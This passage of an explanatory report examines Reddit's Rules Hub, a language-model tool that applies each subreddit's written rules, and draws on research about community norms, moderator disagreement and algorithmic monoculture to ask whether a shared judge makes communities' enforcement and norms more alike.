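# One AI model enforcing many communities' norms, and the risk that the norms become alike

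## What does it mean for one model to judge thousands of communities?

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay up on an online platform. Some platforms do this centrally, with one rulebook and a paid staff. Others use decentralized moderation, in which each community mostly settles its own norms and rules (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026, *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*). The best-documented example is Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums called subreddits. It has more than 100,000 communities (The Next Web, 2026, *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent*) and an audience of 130.3 million people a day (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*).

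On 5 August 2026 Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, a tool that uses large language models (programs that learn to read and write prose from huge amounts of text) to decide whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a community's rule. The communities still write their own rules, but they are beginning to rely on the same tool to apply them. That could make the communities more alike even if nobody at Reddit intends it.

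### How Rules Hub works

The volunteer moderators who run a subreddit write rules in ordinary language, such as "no insulting other members". They then choose which rules the software should enforce automatically and what should happen to a post it flags. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Reddit's list of available actions: "send to queue, filter, or remove". The queue holds items waiting for a moderator's review. Filtering hides a post until a moderator approves it, and removal takes it down before any human has looked at it. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that moderators can try a rule on older posts before they switch it on, and can later read the reason for each action in the logs.

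The harm from a wrong judgment depends on which action a community picks. A volunteer can approve a harmless joke wrongly sent to the queue in a few seconds, but a joke the model removes is gone unless its author complains or a moderator happens to read the log. Hutchinson expects more wrongful removals as people step back from direct assessment, though Reddit has promised a high level of human oversight. Even the queue may be a weaker check than it looks. The Next Web cites research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. It gives no details of the study, and reviewing a moderation queue may be a different kind of task, but a moderator with 200 flagged posts to clear has good reason to accept the model's judgments.

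Moderators of over 700 subreddits, some of them from Reddit's Mod Council Network, had already spent some months testing Rules Hub. These moderators were probably keener and better informed than the average volunteer. In August Reddit opened the tool to all newly created communities and planned a wider release for later in 2026. By 10 September it had extended access to communities with no configuration for Automod, its older keyword tool, and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access, according to its changelog of that date in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026).

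So apart from volunteers, the first communities to get the tool were new ones and ones that had automated little or nothing. That order makes sense for testing software, since there is less to break. But it also means that many of these communities get the model before their members have worked out much of a standard of their own.

### What moderators objected to

The most concrete complaint came from a moderator on r/modnews, where Reddit makes announcements to moderators, who reportedly wrote that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of their community's 8 rules and that "Automod is load bearing". Reddit's vice-president of community reportedly conceded that the new tool was "not even close" to replacing Automod, but kept migration as the goal. Both remarks come from Scott's *Reddit mods*, an undated and apparently AI-written news brief, so the exact figure deserves little weight, and even if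 accurate it describes only one community.

The substance of the complaint has better support. Horne reports that Reddit admitted the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. In the September changelog, Reddit also announced that improvements to the model would let Rules Hub cover some rules "it couldn't previously support".

In that changelog entry, Reddit also wrote that some rules that had been off might turn on as coverage improved, and that it would contact the affected communities beforehand. An improvement to Reddit's model can change enforcement in many subreddits in the same week, even though none of them has changed its rules, whereas replacing a moderator changes enforcement in only one subreddit.

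Part of Reddit's case for the change is that it would help newcomers. Many communities hold back posts from accounts that are too new or have too little karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. Reddit calls these thresholds "invisible barriers" and hopes that better detection will let communities rely on them less. Scott replies that the thresholds also stop spammers and people who open a new account to get round a ban. Both points have merit. Account age is a crude measure of bad intent, but judging the post itself is an improvement only if it is done well.

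It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether Rules Hub is a single model. Neither Horne nor The Next Web names the model behind it, describes its instructions or gives an error rate. Reddit may run several models, or send different kinds of rule to different ones. The number of models matters less than it might seem to whether norms become alike, because the communities would still share whatever set of models Reddit runs.

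### The layers of moderation on Reddit

Rules Hub was added to a system that already had several layers. In a 2024 filing with California's attorney general, Reddit compared that system to a democracy, where everyone can vote, follows common rules and helps set the norms of particular communities.

The common rules are Reddit's site-wide rules, which cover such things as spam and harassment. Reddit enforces them with its own staff and software. No subreddit can opt out of them, so some uniformity among subreddits is deliberate.

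Each subreddit also has its own written rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied 100,000 subreddits and found that these rules depend on the community's context but also share characteristics across the site, so the communities were never wholly distinct.

A community's norms are the standards its moderators and members actually apply, which can differ a good deal from its written rules. A support group for the bereaved and a football forum may both have the rule "be civil", but the support group may apply it to a sarcastic aside, while the football forum may apply it only to threats and slurs. Nobody writes these standards down, partly because they couldn't do so completely, so regulars learn them by watching what gets removed and what gets a laugh.

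Volunteer moderators turn norms into decisions. According to Reddit's filing, they carry out most community moderation on the site without the company's involvement. They sometimes disagree, even within a team, and because rules are open to interpretation, some moderators have interpreted them to get their way over colleagues. This is a real argument for an automated judge, which might settle some of these disputes if it interpreted the rules consistently.

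Automod, which has helped the volunteers for years, works mainly by matching patterns. A moderator lists words, phrases or regular expressions (formulas that describe a pattern of characters, such as any web address ending in a certain way), and the software acts on each post that matches. Moderators can also set conditions on the account that posts, such as the karma thresholds. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) credits the tool with saving time and sparing moderators some distressing material, but people still had to correct its mistakes. A filter for an insult also catches people who quote the insult to complain about it, and it misses cruel remarks made in polite words.

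Reddit plans for Rules Hub, together with Post & Comment Guidance and Safety Filters, to take over Automod's enforcement work. Automod's other functions would stay. According to The Next Web, Reddit has promised not to change any existing enforcement workflow until it has tested the replacement with moderators. Reddit is also restricting access to its public programming interface, so independent bots must move to the company's own Developer Platform. Moderators who dislike the model will still have alternatives, but Reddit will set the terms for using them.

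When thousands of communities use the same language model to enforce their norms, they also share one sense of what counts as rude, off-topic or low-effort. A moderator writes a sentence, and the model's training supplies most of what the sentence leaves open. Automod is also a single program serving thousands of communities, but it has no built-in definition of an insult. Each community supplies its own in a list, line by line, and a moderator who dislikes a result can find the line responsible and change it.

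### Giving a model the written rules

The technique depends on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once, at great expense, on very broad data. Other people then use it for many purposes. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A prompt is the text the model receives for a particular request. It can contain instructions, background and the item to examine.

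Policy-as-prompt means putting the written rules into the model's prompt, without training the model further. In its simplest form, the prompt contains a general instruction, the community's rule and the post, and the model returns a verdict, often with a reason. For the next community, the software swaps in another rule and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Konstantina Palla and colleagues, 2025) sets out this approach and contrasts it with the older one, in which a platform turned its policy into guidelines, people used them to label thousands of posts, and engineers trained a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) on the labels. A change of policy could mean labelling posts again, whereas with a prompt it means editing a sentence. The method suits a site like Reddit because few subreddits have enough past decisions to train a classifier, and their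 volunteer moderators don't have the time.

Palla and colleagues also note that a policy written for people does not translate neatly into a prompt, and that changes in a prompt's structure or formatting can alter the verdicts. They warn of technological determinism in policy-making, where people write the policies that the model handles well instead of the ones they want.

The main alternative is fine-tuning, in which a developer changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as one community's past removals. A variant that takes less computing keeps the original weights fixed and adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one community or purpose.

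Others besides Reddit use written policies this way. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models with downloadable weights that take a developer's policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and classify the content. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better on complex risks. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, takes a list of forbidden categories in its prompt, which users can edit. Any platform, or any single forum with a capable programmer, can now build such a judge.

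Suppose that the support group and the football forum both give the model the rule "be civil", and that the prompt contains nothing else about either of them. The same comment then produces the same input in both places, so apart from random variation in the output, the verdict must be the same too, however good the model is. A better model could guess each forum's norms more accurately only if the prompt included some evidence of them, such as the forum's name, the surrounding conversation or earlier decisions by its moderators.

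### Counting the errors

Most studies of automated moderation use a few standard measures to compare a model's decisions with those of human moderators. Suppose a hypothetical subreddit receives 1,000 comments, of which its moderators would remove 50.

| | Moderators would remove | Moderators would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 40 | 20 |
| Model lets stand | 10 | 930 |

False flags are the 20 comments that the model flags but the moderators would keep. Missed violations are the 10 comments that the moderators would remove but the model doesn't flag. Accuracy is the share of all comments on which the model's verdict matches the moderators', which is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, which is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the model catches, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

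Accuracy is often the least useful measure, though it sounds the most natural. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate in this subreddit, because 950 of the comments are fine. Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. A model that flags more readily catches more violations but also flags more innocent comments, so a community has to decide which mistake it minds more. A forum for abuse survivors may accept many false flags to keep one cruel reply out, while a forum for political argument may prefer to let some violations through rather than flag innocent comments.

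All these figures are calculated as if the moderators' decisions were always right, which is a simplification. Moderators disagree with one another and never see some of what people post, so a "false flag" in a dataset may be a nasty comment that nobody reported. Still, a community's moderators are the obvious people to compare a model with when testing whether it applies that community's own standard.

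### Two separate questions

Reddit has limited how many subreddits one person may moderate, a change it said would affect only 0.1% of active moderators. Ars Technica's *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* reports that a Reddit employee defended the limit by arguing that unique communities need unique moderation teams. If a few people moderating too many forums could make those forums less distinct, a model that could judge nearly all of them might do the same. The comparison with Rules Hub is imperfect, since its model does not write the rules and moderators can overrule it.

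That worry contains two claims, and they need different evidence. The first is that a shared model flattens enforcement, meaning that its verdicts differ less between communities than those of their own moderators do. Suppose the same 100 mildly rude comments were posted in both forums. The support group's moderators would remove 40 and the football forum's 5, while the model would remove 20 and 15. The gap between the forums would shrink from 35 comments to 5. Overall figures can hide this change. Across both forums, the model would remove 35 comments where the moderators would have removed 45, which looks like mild leniency, even though it would remove half as many as the support group's moderators and three times as many as the football forum's.

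The second claim is that the norms themselves converge, so that the bereaved and the football fans come to want more similar things. Members might learn what is acceptable from the removals and adjust. Moderators might reword a rule until the tool can enforce it, or stop caring about a rule it can't enforce.

Enforcement could flatten without norms converging, and norms could converge without enforcement flattening. If moderators keep reversing the model's mistakes, a norm may survive much flattened enforcement. Even if a model followed every rule exactly, and so flattened nothing, norms could still converge if moderators everywhere began to write the kinds of rule it follows best. Researchers can already test for flattening by running a model on past posts and comparing its decisions with what moderators did, but convergence takes years to show. Reddit opened Rules Hub beyond its test group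 only in August 2026, so for now arguments for or against convergence have to rest on older tools, experiments and theory.

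## How different are communities' norms to begin with?

A shared AI model can make enforcement more alike only to the extent that communities enforced different standards before using it. Reddit communities did enforce different standards, though they differed less than their range of subjects would suggest. Most of the evidence predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it gives a fair picture of how volunteers and keyword filters moderated on their own.

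### What communities write down

Many communities have no written rules. Fiesler and colleagues manually checked 1,000 subreddits drawn at random from the 10,000 most popular and found rules on 523 of them. In their larger set of 100,000, which included many barely active forums, a classifier detected rules on only about a quarter. Policy-as-prompt has no local rules to apply in such communities.

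The 523 subreddits had about seven rules each. 45% had a rule about the format of posts, 40% asked for civility in general terms and 39% banned off-topic material. Specific rules against harassment (24%) and hate speech (20%) were less common, and only 4% had a rule about politics. Reddit's site-wide rules already banned harassment, so many moderators presumably saw no need to repeat the ban.

A forum's subject predicted its rules better than its size did. Among art forums, 85% had formatting rules and 56% had copyright rules, which makes sense because people who post their own art worry about theft. Among politics forums, 78% prohibited "personal armies", which means recruiting other users to gang up on someone. That also makes sense where people argue about elections, though the percentage is rough because the sample contained only 17 politics forums.

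### What moderators remove

Much moderation follows norms that aren't in a community's written rules, so *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied removed comments instead. The researchers collected 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large English-language subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a separate classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each community would have removed it.

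Next they grouped the subreddits whose classifiers gave similar answers, and read samples of the comments to work out which norm each kind of comment had broken. They identified 44 norms.

| Who enforces the norm | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 100 subreddits | 8 | Racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography, abuse of moderators |
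| A group of subreddits | 21 | Jokes (r/science, r/AskHistorians and others), comments that only say thanks (r/worldnews, r/pics and others) |
| A single subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories (r/askscience), arguing with the person who posted (r/creepyPMs) |

Of the 100 subreddits, 96 fell into six groups and four belonged to none. The groups did not follow subject matter closely. The largest, with 43 subreddits, included two American football forums, r/nfl and r/CFB, along with r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, so a support group and a football forum may have more in common than their topics suggest. But the grouping is coarse, and two forums in the same group can differ a lot in how they treat a sarcastic remark.

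The table counts kinds of norm, not removals. A single kind might account for a large share of all removals, so the proportion that rest on a common standard could be very different from 8 in 44. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of the proportions. It gathered about 20,000 removed comments, from some 3,200 subreddits, for which a moderator had publicly named the rule at issue. Incivility and hate speech accounted for 55% of the removals. The rest broke rules on matters such as spam, format and relevance, where a post that one forum removes is more likely to be normal in another. Moderators who explain themselves may not be typical, but a judge that recognised only abuse would clearly miss many of the comments they remove.

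The classifiers in the 2018 study were also rather weak. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.4%. On an even mix of removed and kept comments, a program that flagged everything would get about 67%. The weakness matters more for the local norms than for the common ones. For the eight common norms, at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove the same comment, and that much agreement is hard to attribute to chance. When only one classifier would remove a comment, the community may have an unusual norm or the classifier may be wrong. A classifier also can't learn a norm that nobody has broken. If no one had ever posted spoilers in a forum, its classifier wouldn't flag them, even if the moderators would want them removed.

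Most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified were not in the communities' written rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for instance, removed comments that cited Wikipedia to support an argument, though the subreddit had no rule against this.

### The same words, different limits

Some written rules explicitly let moderators decide where the limit is. For example, r/Minecraft tells members to keep self-promotion to a minimum and says removal is "at the discretion of the mod team" (quoted in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, 2026).

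Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, tried to recover these unwritten limits from the same removals of 2016 and 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a model that splits a comment at random into two parts, scores each part separately, and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. This teaches the model how much each part contributes, so it can then score a phrase of two or three words by itself.

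Kim and colleagues ran the same long list of phrases through each subreddit's model, which estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely moderators were to remove a comment containing each phrase. "Holy shit" scored 0.51 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/history. Half the comments in the training data had been removed, so the phrase was almost no help in predicting removal in r/politics, but it strongly predicted removal in r/history.

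Communities differed over off-topic posts too. Rules against them are among the most common on Reddit, but place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" scored much higher in r/Games, a video-game forum, than in other communities. Kim and colleagues infer that r/Games enforced the rule unusually strictly. Its moderators also often removed criticism of game companies, which few outsiders would expect a rule about civility or low-quality comments to cover. Across Reddit, scores for the word "mod" ranged from 0.18 to 0.99, so some communities apparently tolerated talk about their moderators while others removed nearly all of it.

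These scores aren't real chances of removal, because moderators had removed about half the comments in the training data, while on Reddit they remove only about 5%. The models also learned associations that no moderator would defend. When the researchers generated 50 harmless comments that mentioned a "mod", 16 of 60 models flagged every one, probably because people who mention moderators are often complaining about them. The models also saw each comment without the conversation around it. The table is good evidence that communities' limits differ, but weaker evidence of where each community's limits are.

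Kim and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on one subreddit's moderation decisions at a time. Given a removed comment and a kept one from that subreddit, the model ranked the removed one as worse about 90% of the time. They then trained a model on pooled decisions from 60 subreddits, without telling it which forum each comment came from. It was right about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so its advantage over guessing was three-quarters as large as the local models'. Some of the remaining gap may have other causes, since the test covered 97 subreddits and the pool only 60. The results still suggest that much of what moderators do is common to most forums, and that ignoring the rest makes a model noticeably less accurate.

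### Moderators of the same community disagree

Most moderation teams don't apply a single standard, although this report has so far treated each community as if it had one. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits, with 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove something. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of logged actions, which they describe as one case in seven.

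Many of these disputes were hardly disagreements about norms. In 46% of them, at least one of the moderators was a bot, and usually a filter had removed something and a person had restored it. For example, a filter against racist language removed a comment in which a self-described "europoor" joked about body fat. Restoring that comment corrects a crude tool's mistake and is little evidence of what the moderation team believes.

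It is harder to tell how often human moderators contradicted each other, because two of the published figures are hard to reconcile. One is that 54% of disputed cases involved only humans, which would be about 7% of all actions. The other is that a human made both the first and the last decision in just 8% of disputed cases, which would be about 1% of all actions. Moderators probably disagreed more often than the logs show, because a dispute is logged only if a second moderator looks at the same comment and reverses the decision, and busy volunteers have little reason to recheck each other's work. The rate may also be different elsewhere, since the 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial.

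Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases with a recorded reason, against 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one forum descending on another to disrupt it) were also over-represented, while disputes about format, links and spam were comparatively rare. A moderator has to judge the author's intent to decide whether a comment is trolling, whereas anyone can check whether a title is too long.

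The more experienced moderator seems to prevail in some of these cases. In 11,587 pairs of contradictory human decisions, the moderator who reversed the other's decision had served an average of 51 days longer. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of competence, but the gap is small, and seniority may give moderators more confidence to overrule others as well as better judgment. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of how moderators use Reddit's review queue, points out that moderators can also share a goal and still take very different actions to reach it.

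Disagreement among moderators limits how closely any judge can match "the" norm of a community. Suppose two moderators split a forum's queue evenly and would disagree about 10% of the comments. On those comments, a model's decision would match that of the moderator on duty only half the time, so even the best possible judge would agree with the team's record on no more than 95% of all comments. On a test made up only of comments the two disagree about, no judge, including a third moderator, could do better than 50%.

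Disagreement within moderation teams also complicates comparisons between communities. If both teams are split over a comment, a model that gives it the same verdict in both forums hasn't erased a clear difference between them. Flattening is a more serious concern where each team is fairly united and the two teams want opposite things, as with jokes, which r/AskHistorians removes and almost every other forum allows.

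### Communities were already growing more alike

Reddit communities' norms were already changing before any language model was used to judge them, partly towards uniformity. The most direct pressure came from Reddit's site-wide rules, and some volunteer moderators go further than these rules require. Alipour and colleagues found moderators justifying bulk removals as a way to avoid intervention by "Anti-Evil Operations", an account run by Reddit's corporate moderators. In extreme cases, such intervention can lead Reddit to close a subreddit or replace its moderators.

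Communities also borrow rules from one another, though they seldom copy the wording. Fiesler and colleagues found that only 3% of the rules they read appeared verbatim on more than one subreddit, and that 18% of the subreddits with rules shared at least one. Kinds of rules spread more easily than exact wording. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, followed the archived rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 and sorted them into twelve categories. Over those years, communities moved from having few rules towards heavier, more formal regulation. Existing subreddits added rules far more readily than they dropped them, and new ones increasingly started with a ready-made set.

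Van Koevering and colleagues found that growth was the strongest predictor that a community would adopt a rule, whatever its neighbours were doing. This convergence is fairly harmless, since large forums run into similar problems. But rules also spread between communities that shared moderators, who brought their habits with them, and between communities on similar topics. Other communities did not model their rules on famous, high-traffic subreddits.

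Communities borrow rules for reasons besides practical need. In *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and independent social media servers. The leaders adopted rules partly to deal with problems, but also to look legitimate to other communities and to define their own community's purpose. A forum might therefore adopt a rule because respectable forums have it. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers deliberately chose communities whose rules were much like those of others.

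Subreddits that shared many users, however, tended to develop different rules. Van Koevering and colleagues attribute this to competition, because a second forum for the same people needs to offer something the first does not. Communities on similar topics copied each other's rules about content but resisted copying those about behaviour and day-to-day operation.

Van Koevering and colleagues used a language model to sort the rules, and its labels matched those of the majority of human coders on only 67% of a test sample, though the coders often disagreed among themselves. A more important limitation is that two communities' rules against harassment go in the same category even if the communities mean different things by harassment. The study is therefore good evidence that rulebooks converged, but it provides little evidence about whether norms did.

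The realistic alternative to a shared judge is a site where communities already agree about slurs, volunteers carry rules from one forum to the next, and moderators on the same team contradict each other over hard cases. Any tool would seem to make enforcement more uniform if compared with an imaginary Reddit in which every forum applies its own distinct standard perfectly, and so would the present moderators. But when people borrowed a rule against rudeness, they still decided for themselves what was rude. Much of the variety that remained after communities' rules grew more alike lies in those decisions, and a shared judge takes over part of them.

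## What does research on shared algorithms predict, and how would flattening be measured?

Well before Reddit launched Rules Hub, researchers were studying algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms built from the same parts. Most of them were thinking of job applications and loans. Their work gives good reason to expect that a shared model will repeat its mistakes in many communities. It is less useful for predicting flattening, because it usually assumes that each decision has one right answer, whereas a joke that is welcome in one forum may be unwelcome in another.

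### A more accurate tool can leave everyone worse off

Warnings about monoculture often use an analogy from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without that kind of disaster.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The candidates have a true order of merit, which neither firm can see. Each firm can have its own staff rank them or use a ranking from an outside algorithm. The two staffs are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in a random order. The first takes the top person on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked person left on its list.

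The firm that goes first always gains from a more accurate list. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice, when an independent ranking of its own would often have given it its own first choice. Under many standard assumptions about error, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. An independent ranking therefore helps the second firm even if it is no more accurate than the algorithm, and the algorithm has to be noticeably more accurate to make up for losing that independence.

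Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by using it or by relying on its own staff. A firm that relies on its staff does better when its rival does the same, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates to hire. So both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm will want to use it whatever the other does, and both will still be worse off than if it had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

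The losses in the worked examples are small. In one, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the type of error. It disappears under the Plackett-Luce model, a widely used model of ranking, and each firm should then use the best list it can get.

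This paradox depends on scarcity, so it doesn't apply well to moderation. When one firm hires a candidate, the other can't, but a forum that keeps a comment takes nothing away from other forums. An independent opinion is still valuable in moderation, because a volunteer who is less accurate than the model overall may catch some of its mistakes, while another copy of the model will tend to repeat them.

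### Failing the same person everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people whom algorithms judge. They proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if decision-makers build their systems from the same parts, such as the same training data or foundation model, those systems will tend to fail the same people. They call this outcome homogenization and measure it with a ratio, H:

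H = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ product of the separate failure rates

The product on the right is the share of people whom every decision-maker would fail if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose each person in a group posts once in each of three communities, and each community wrongly removes 10% of the posts. If the mistakes are independent, 0.1% of people will lose all three posts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If 4% actually do, H is 0.04 ÷ 0.001 = 40. An H of 1 would mean that shared failures were no more common than independence predicts. The highest possible H here is 100, reached when all three communities wrongly remove posts from the same 10% of people. If each community wrongly removed only 1% of posts, the maximum would be 10,000, so comparing H between systems with very different error rates is risky.

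Sharing a judge doesn't by itself increase the number of wrongful removals. In this example there are 30 for every 100 people, whether the mistakes are independent or identical. With independent mistakes, about 27 people in 100 lose at least one post and hardly anyone loses all three. With identical mistakes, 10 people lose all three posts and the other 90 lose none.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the concentrated pattern is worse, at least for jobs, credit and education. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they reason that a person turned down by one employer can try another, but being turned down by every employer prevents them from taking part in society as an equal. Losing access to gardening forums is less serious. But people whose posts keep disappearing from a forum are usually told to find another one, and that advice is much less useful if the same model judges posts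 there too.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 model) reply that this objection fails for hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the firms use, and the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. They accept that their argument doesn't work if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but say that this amounts to imagining more jobs. A forum, however, has no fixed number of places and can keep every comment that meets its standard, so their defence of shared algorithms in hiring doesn't apply to shared judges in moderation.

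Another of their arguments applies better to a shared judge, provided that someone outside the platform can test the judge. When one algorithm makes all the decisions, an auditor can trace a bias to it and its developer can fix the bias everywhere at once, whereas the combined effects of many algorithms are hard to untangle.

### What sharing did in experiments

To test the effect of shared training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained separate models to predict different things about the same people. With US census records, for instance, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another predicted their income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether they had health insurance. The researchers compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from a separate sample of the same size, drawn from the same records. They also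 used data on 1,000 German credit contracts and about 21,800 American law students. They tried four kinds of model and averaged each result over 25 runs.

Sharing the training data generally raised H, although there were exceptions. The two versions had nearly identical error rates, so someone who checked only accuracy would have seen no difference. Checking for racial bias would not have revealed much either. In the census data, H was close to 1 for racial groups and higher for individuals, so a model can treat groups about equally and still repeatedly fail the same individuals.

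In the theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) help explain why shared data can have this effect. They ask whether a developer with only one dataset can still produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on where the mistakes come from. If they come from chance events during training, such as the random numbers a training program starts with, retraining on the same data with new random numbers can produce models that make different mistakes. For learning methods that meet a certain stability condition, the probability that all the models fail a given person shrinks exponentially as the developer adds models.

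Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, and retraining does little to fix them. Suppose that one person in 1,000 writes in a dialect that a model will mistake for abuse unless it has seen examples. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one who writes that way, in which case every model trained on it will lack the examples it needs. With a sample of 5,000 the chance falls below 1%, and each further tenfold reduction takes about another 2,300 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case collecting more data is unavoidable. Language models learn from much larger samples than these, but the habits of a forum with 300 members may still be almost absent from their training data.

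Bommasani and colleagues got much less consistent results from sharing a foundation model. For images, they built models to detect whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace. They trained some from scratch and based others on CLIP, an existing image model, using either fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, or probing, which leaves the weights alone and trains only a simple classifier on top. The models trained from scratch had the highest H, followed by the probed models and then the fine-tuned ones. The hypothesis had predicted that the models trained from scratch would have the lowest H, since they shared the least. The researchers suspect that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so.

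For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks, including recognising hate speech on a white supremacist forum. Probing again led to more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning. They also tried a method called BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the weights unchanged. Its results were about the same as those of full fine-tuning, although it should have behaved much like probing.

The number of shared weights is evidently a poor guide to how similar two systems' failures will be. That is mildly encouraging for adapters, which also leave nearly all of a model's weights fixed. The implications are less clear for policy-as-prompt, which changes no weights. The component-sharing hypothesis would predict very similar failures, but these 2022 experiments included no models that took written instructions.

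### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt that using models from different companies would do much to help communities avoid a shared judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers looked at the questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

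Models from the same company made mistakes that were more alike. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms rank applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would be expected to get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. The 20% isn't a measure of injustice, because some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job. Random ranking left the fewest applicants without an interview, but it is useless for choosing staff.

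In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that findings like these depend heavily on the baseline. Models may fail together just because some questions are hard. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, using data from the same two sources, the extra agreement between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That doesn't settle the matter, because they judged how hard a question was only by how many models got it wrong. A blind spot shared by all the models would therefore look like a difficult question, which makes monoculture hardest to measure where it is strongest. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared once they added other companies' models. In the more varied of their two datasets, models also clustered more by who had built them than by what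 they were good at, which suggests that some of the monoculture is real.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied people's preferences among chatbot replies, which are closer to judgments about rudeness than exam answers are. The study surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four replies to each. Some sets of replies contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with an emphasis on physical and economic security. Preferences varied widely within every country.

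The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expressive replies, and the range they covered matched only 41% of people's scores. When a model wrote four separate replies to a request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, but asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Replies that one model wrote in this way were also better for teaching models about people's differing preferences than ordinary replies from all 21. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset with 233,319 comparisons between replies.

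The models wrote these replies themselves, and a model might be more flexible when it judges other people's comments. But the results give some idea of what a shared judge falls back on when a rule such as "be civil" leaves a case open. They also suggest that the models can represent other values but need to be asked, and a prompt that describes a community only by a two-word rule barely does that.

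Models may be unusually uniform even when they work from written instructions. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares agreement among models with agreement among human readers on the same scale, and reports more among models. It also cites an experiment by Gilardi and colleagues in which a language model, crowd workers and trained annotators classified texts using the same written guidelines. On average, the model was more consistent than either group of people. This consistency doesn't show whether the model has understood the local standard, though platforms and moderators might well count it as a success.

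### Communities are not employers

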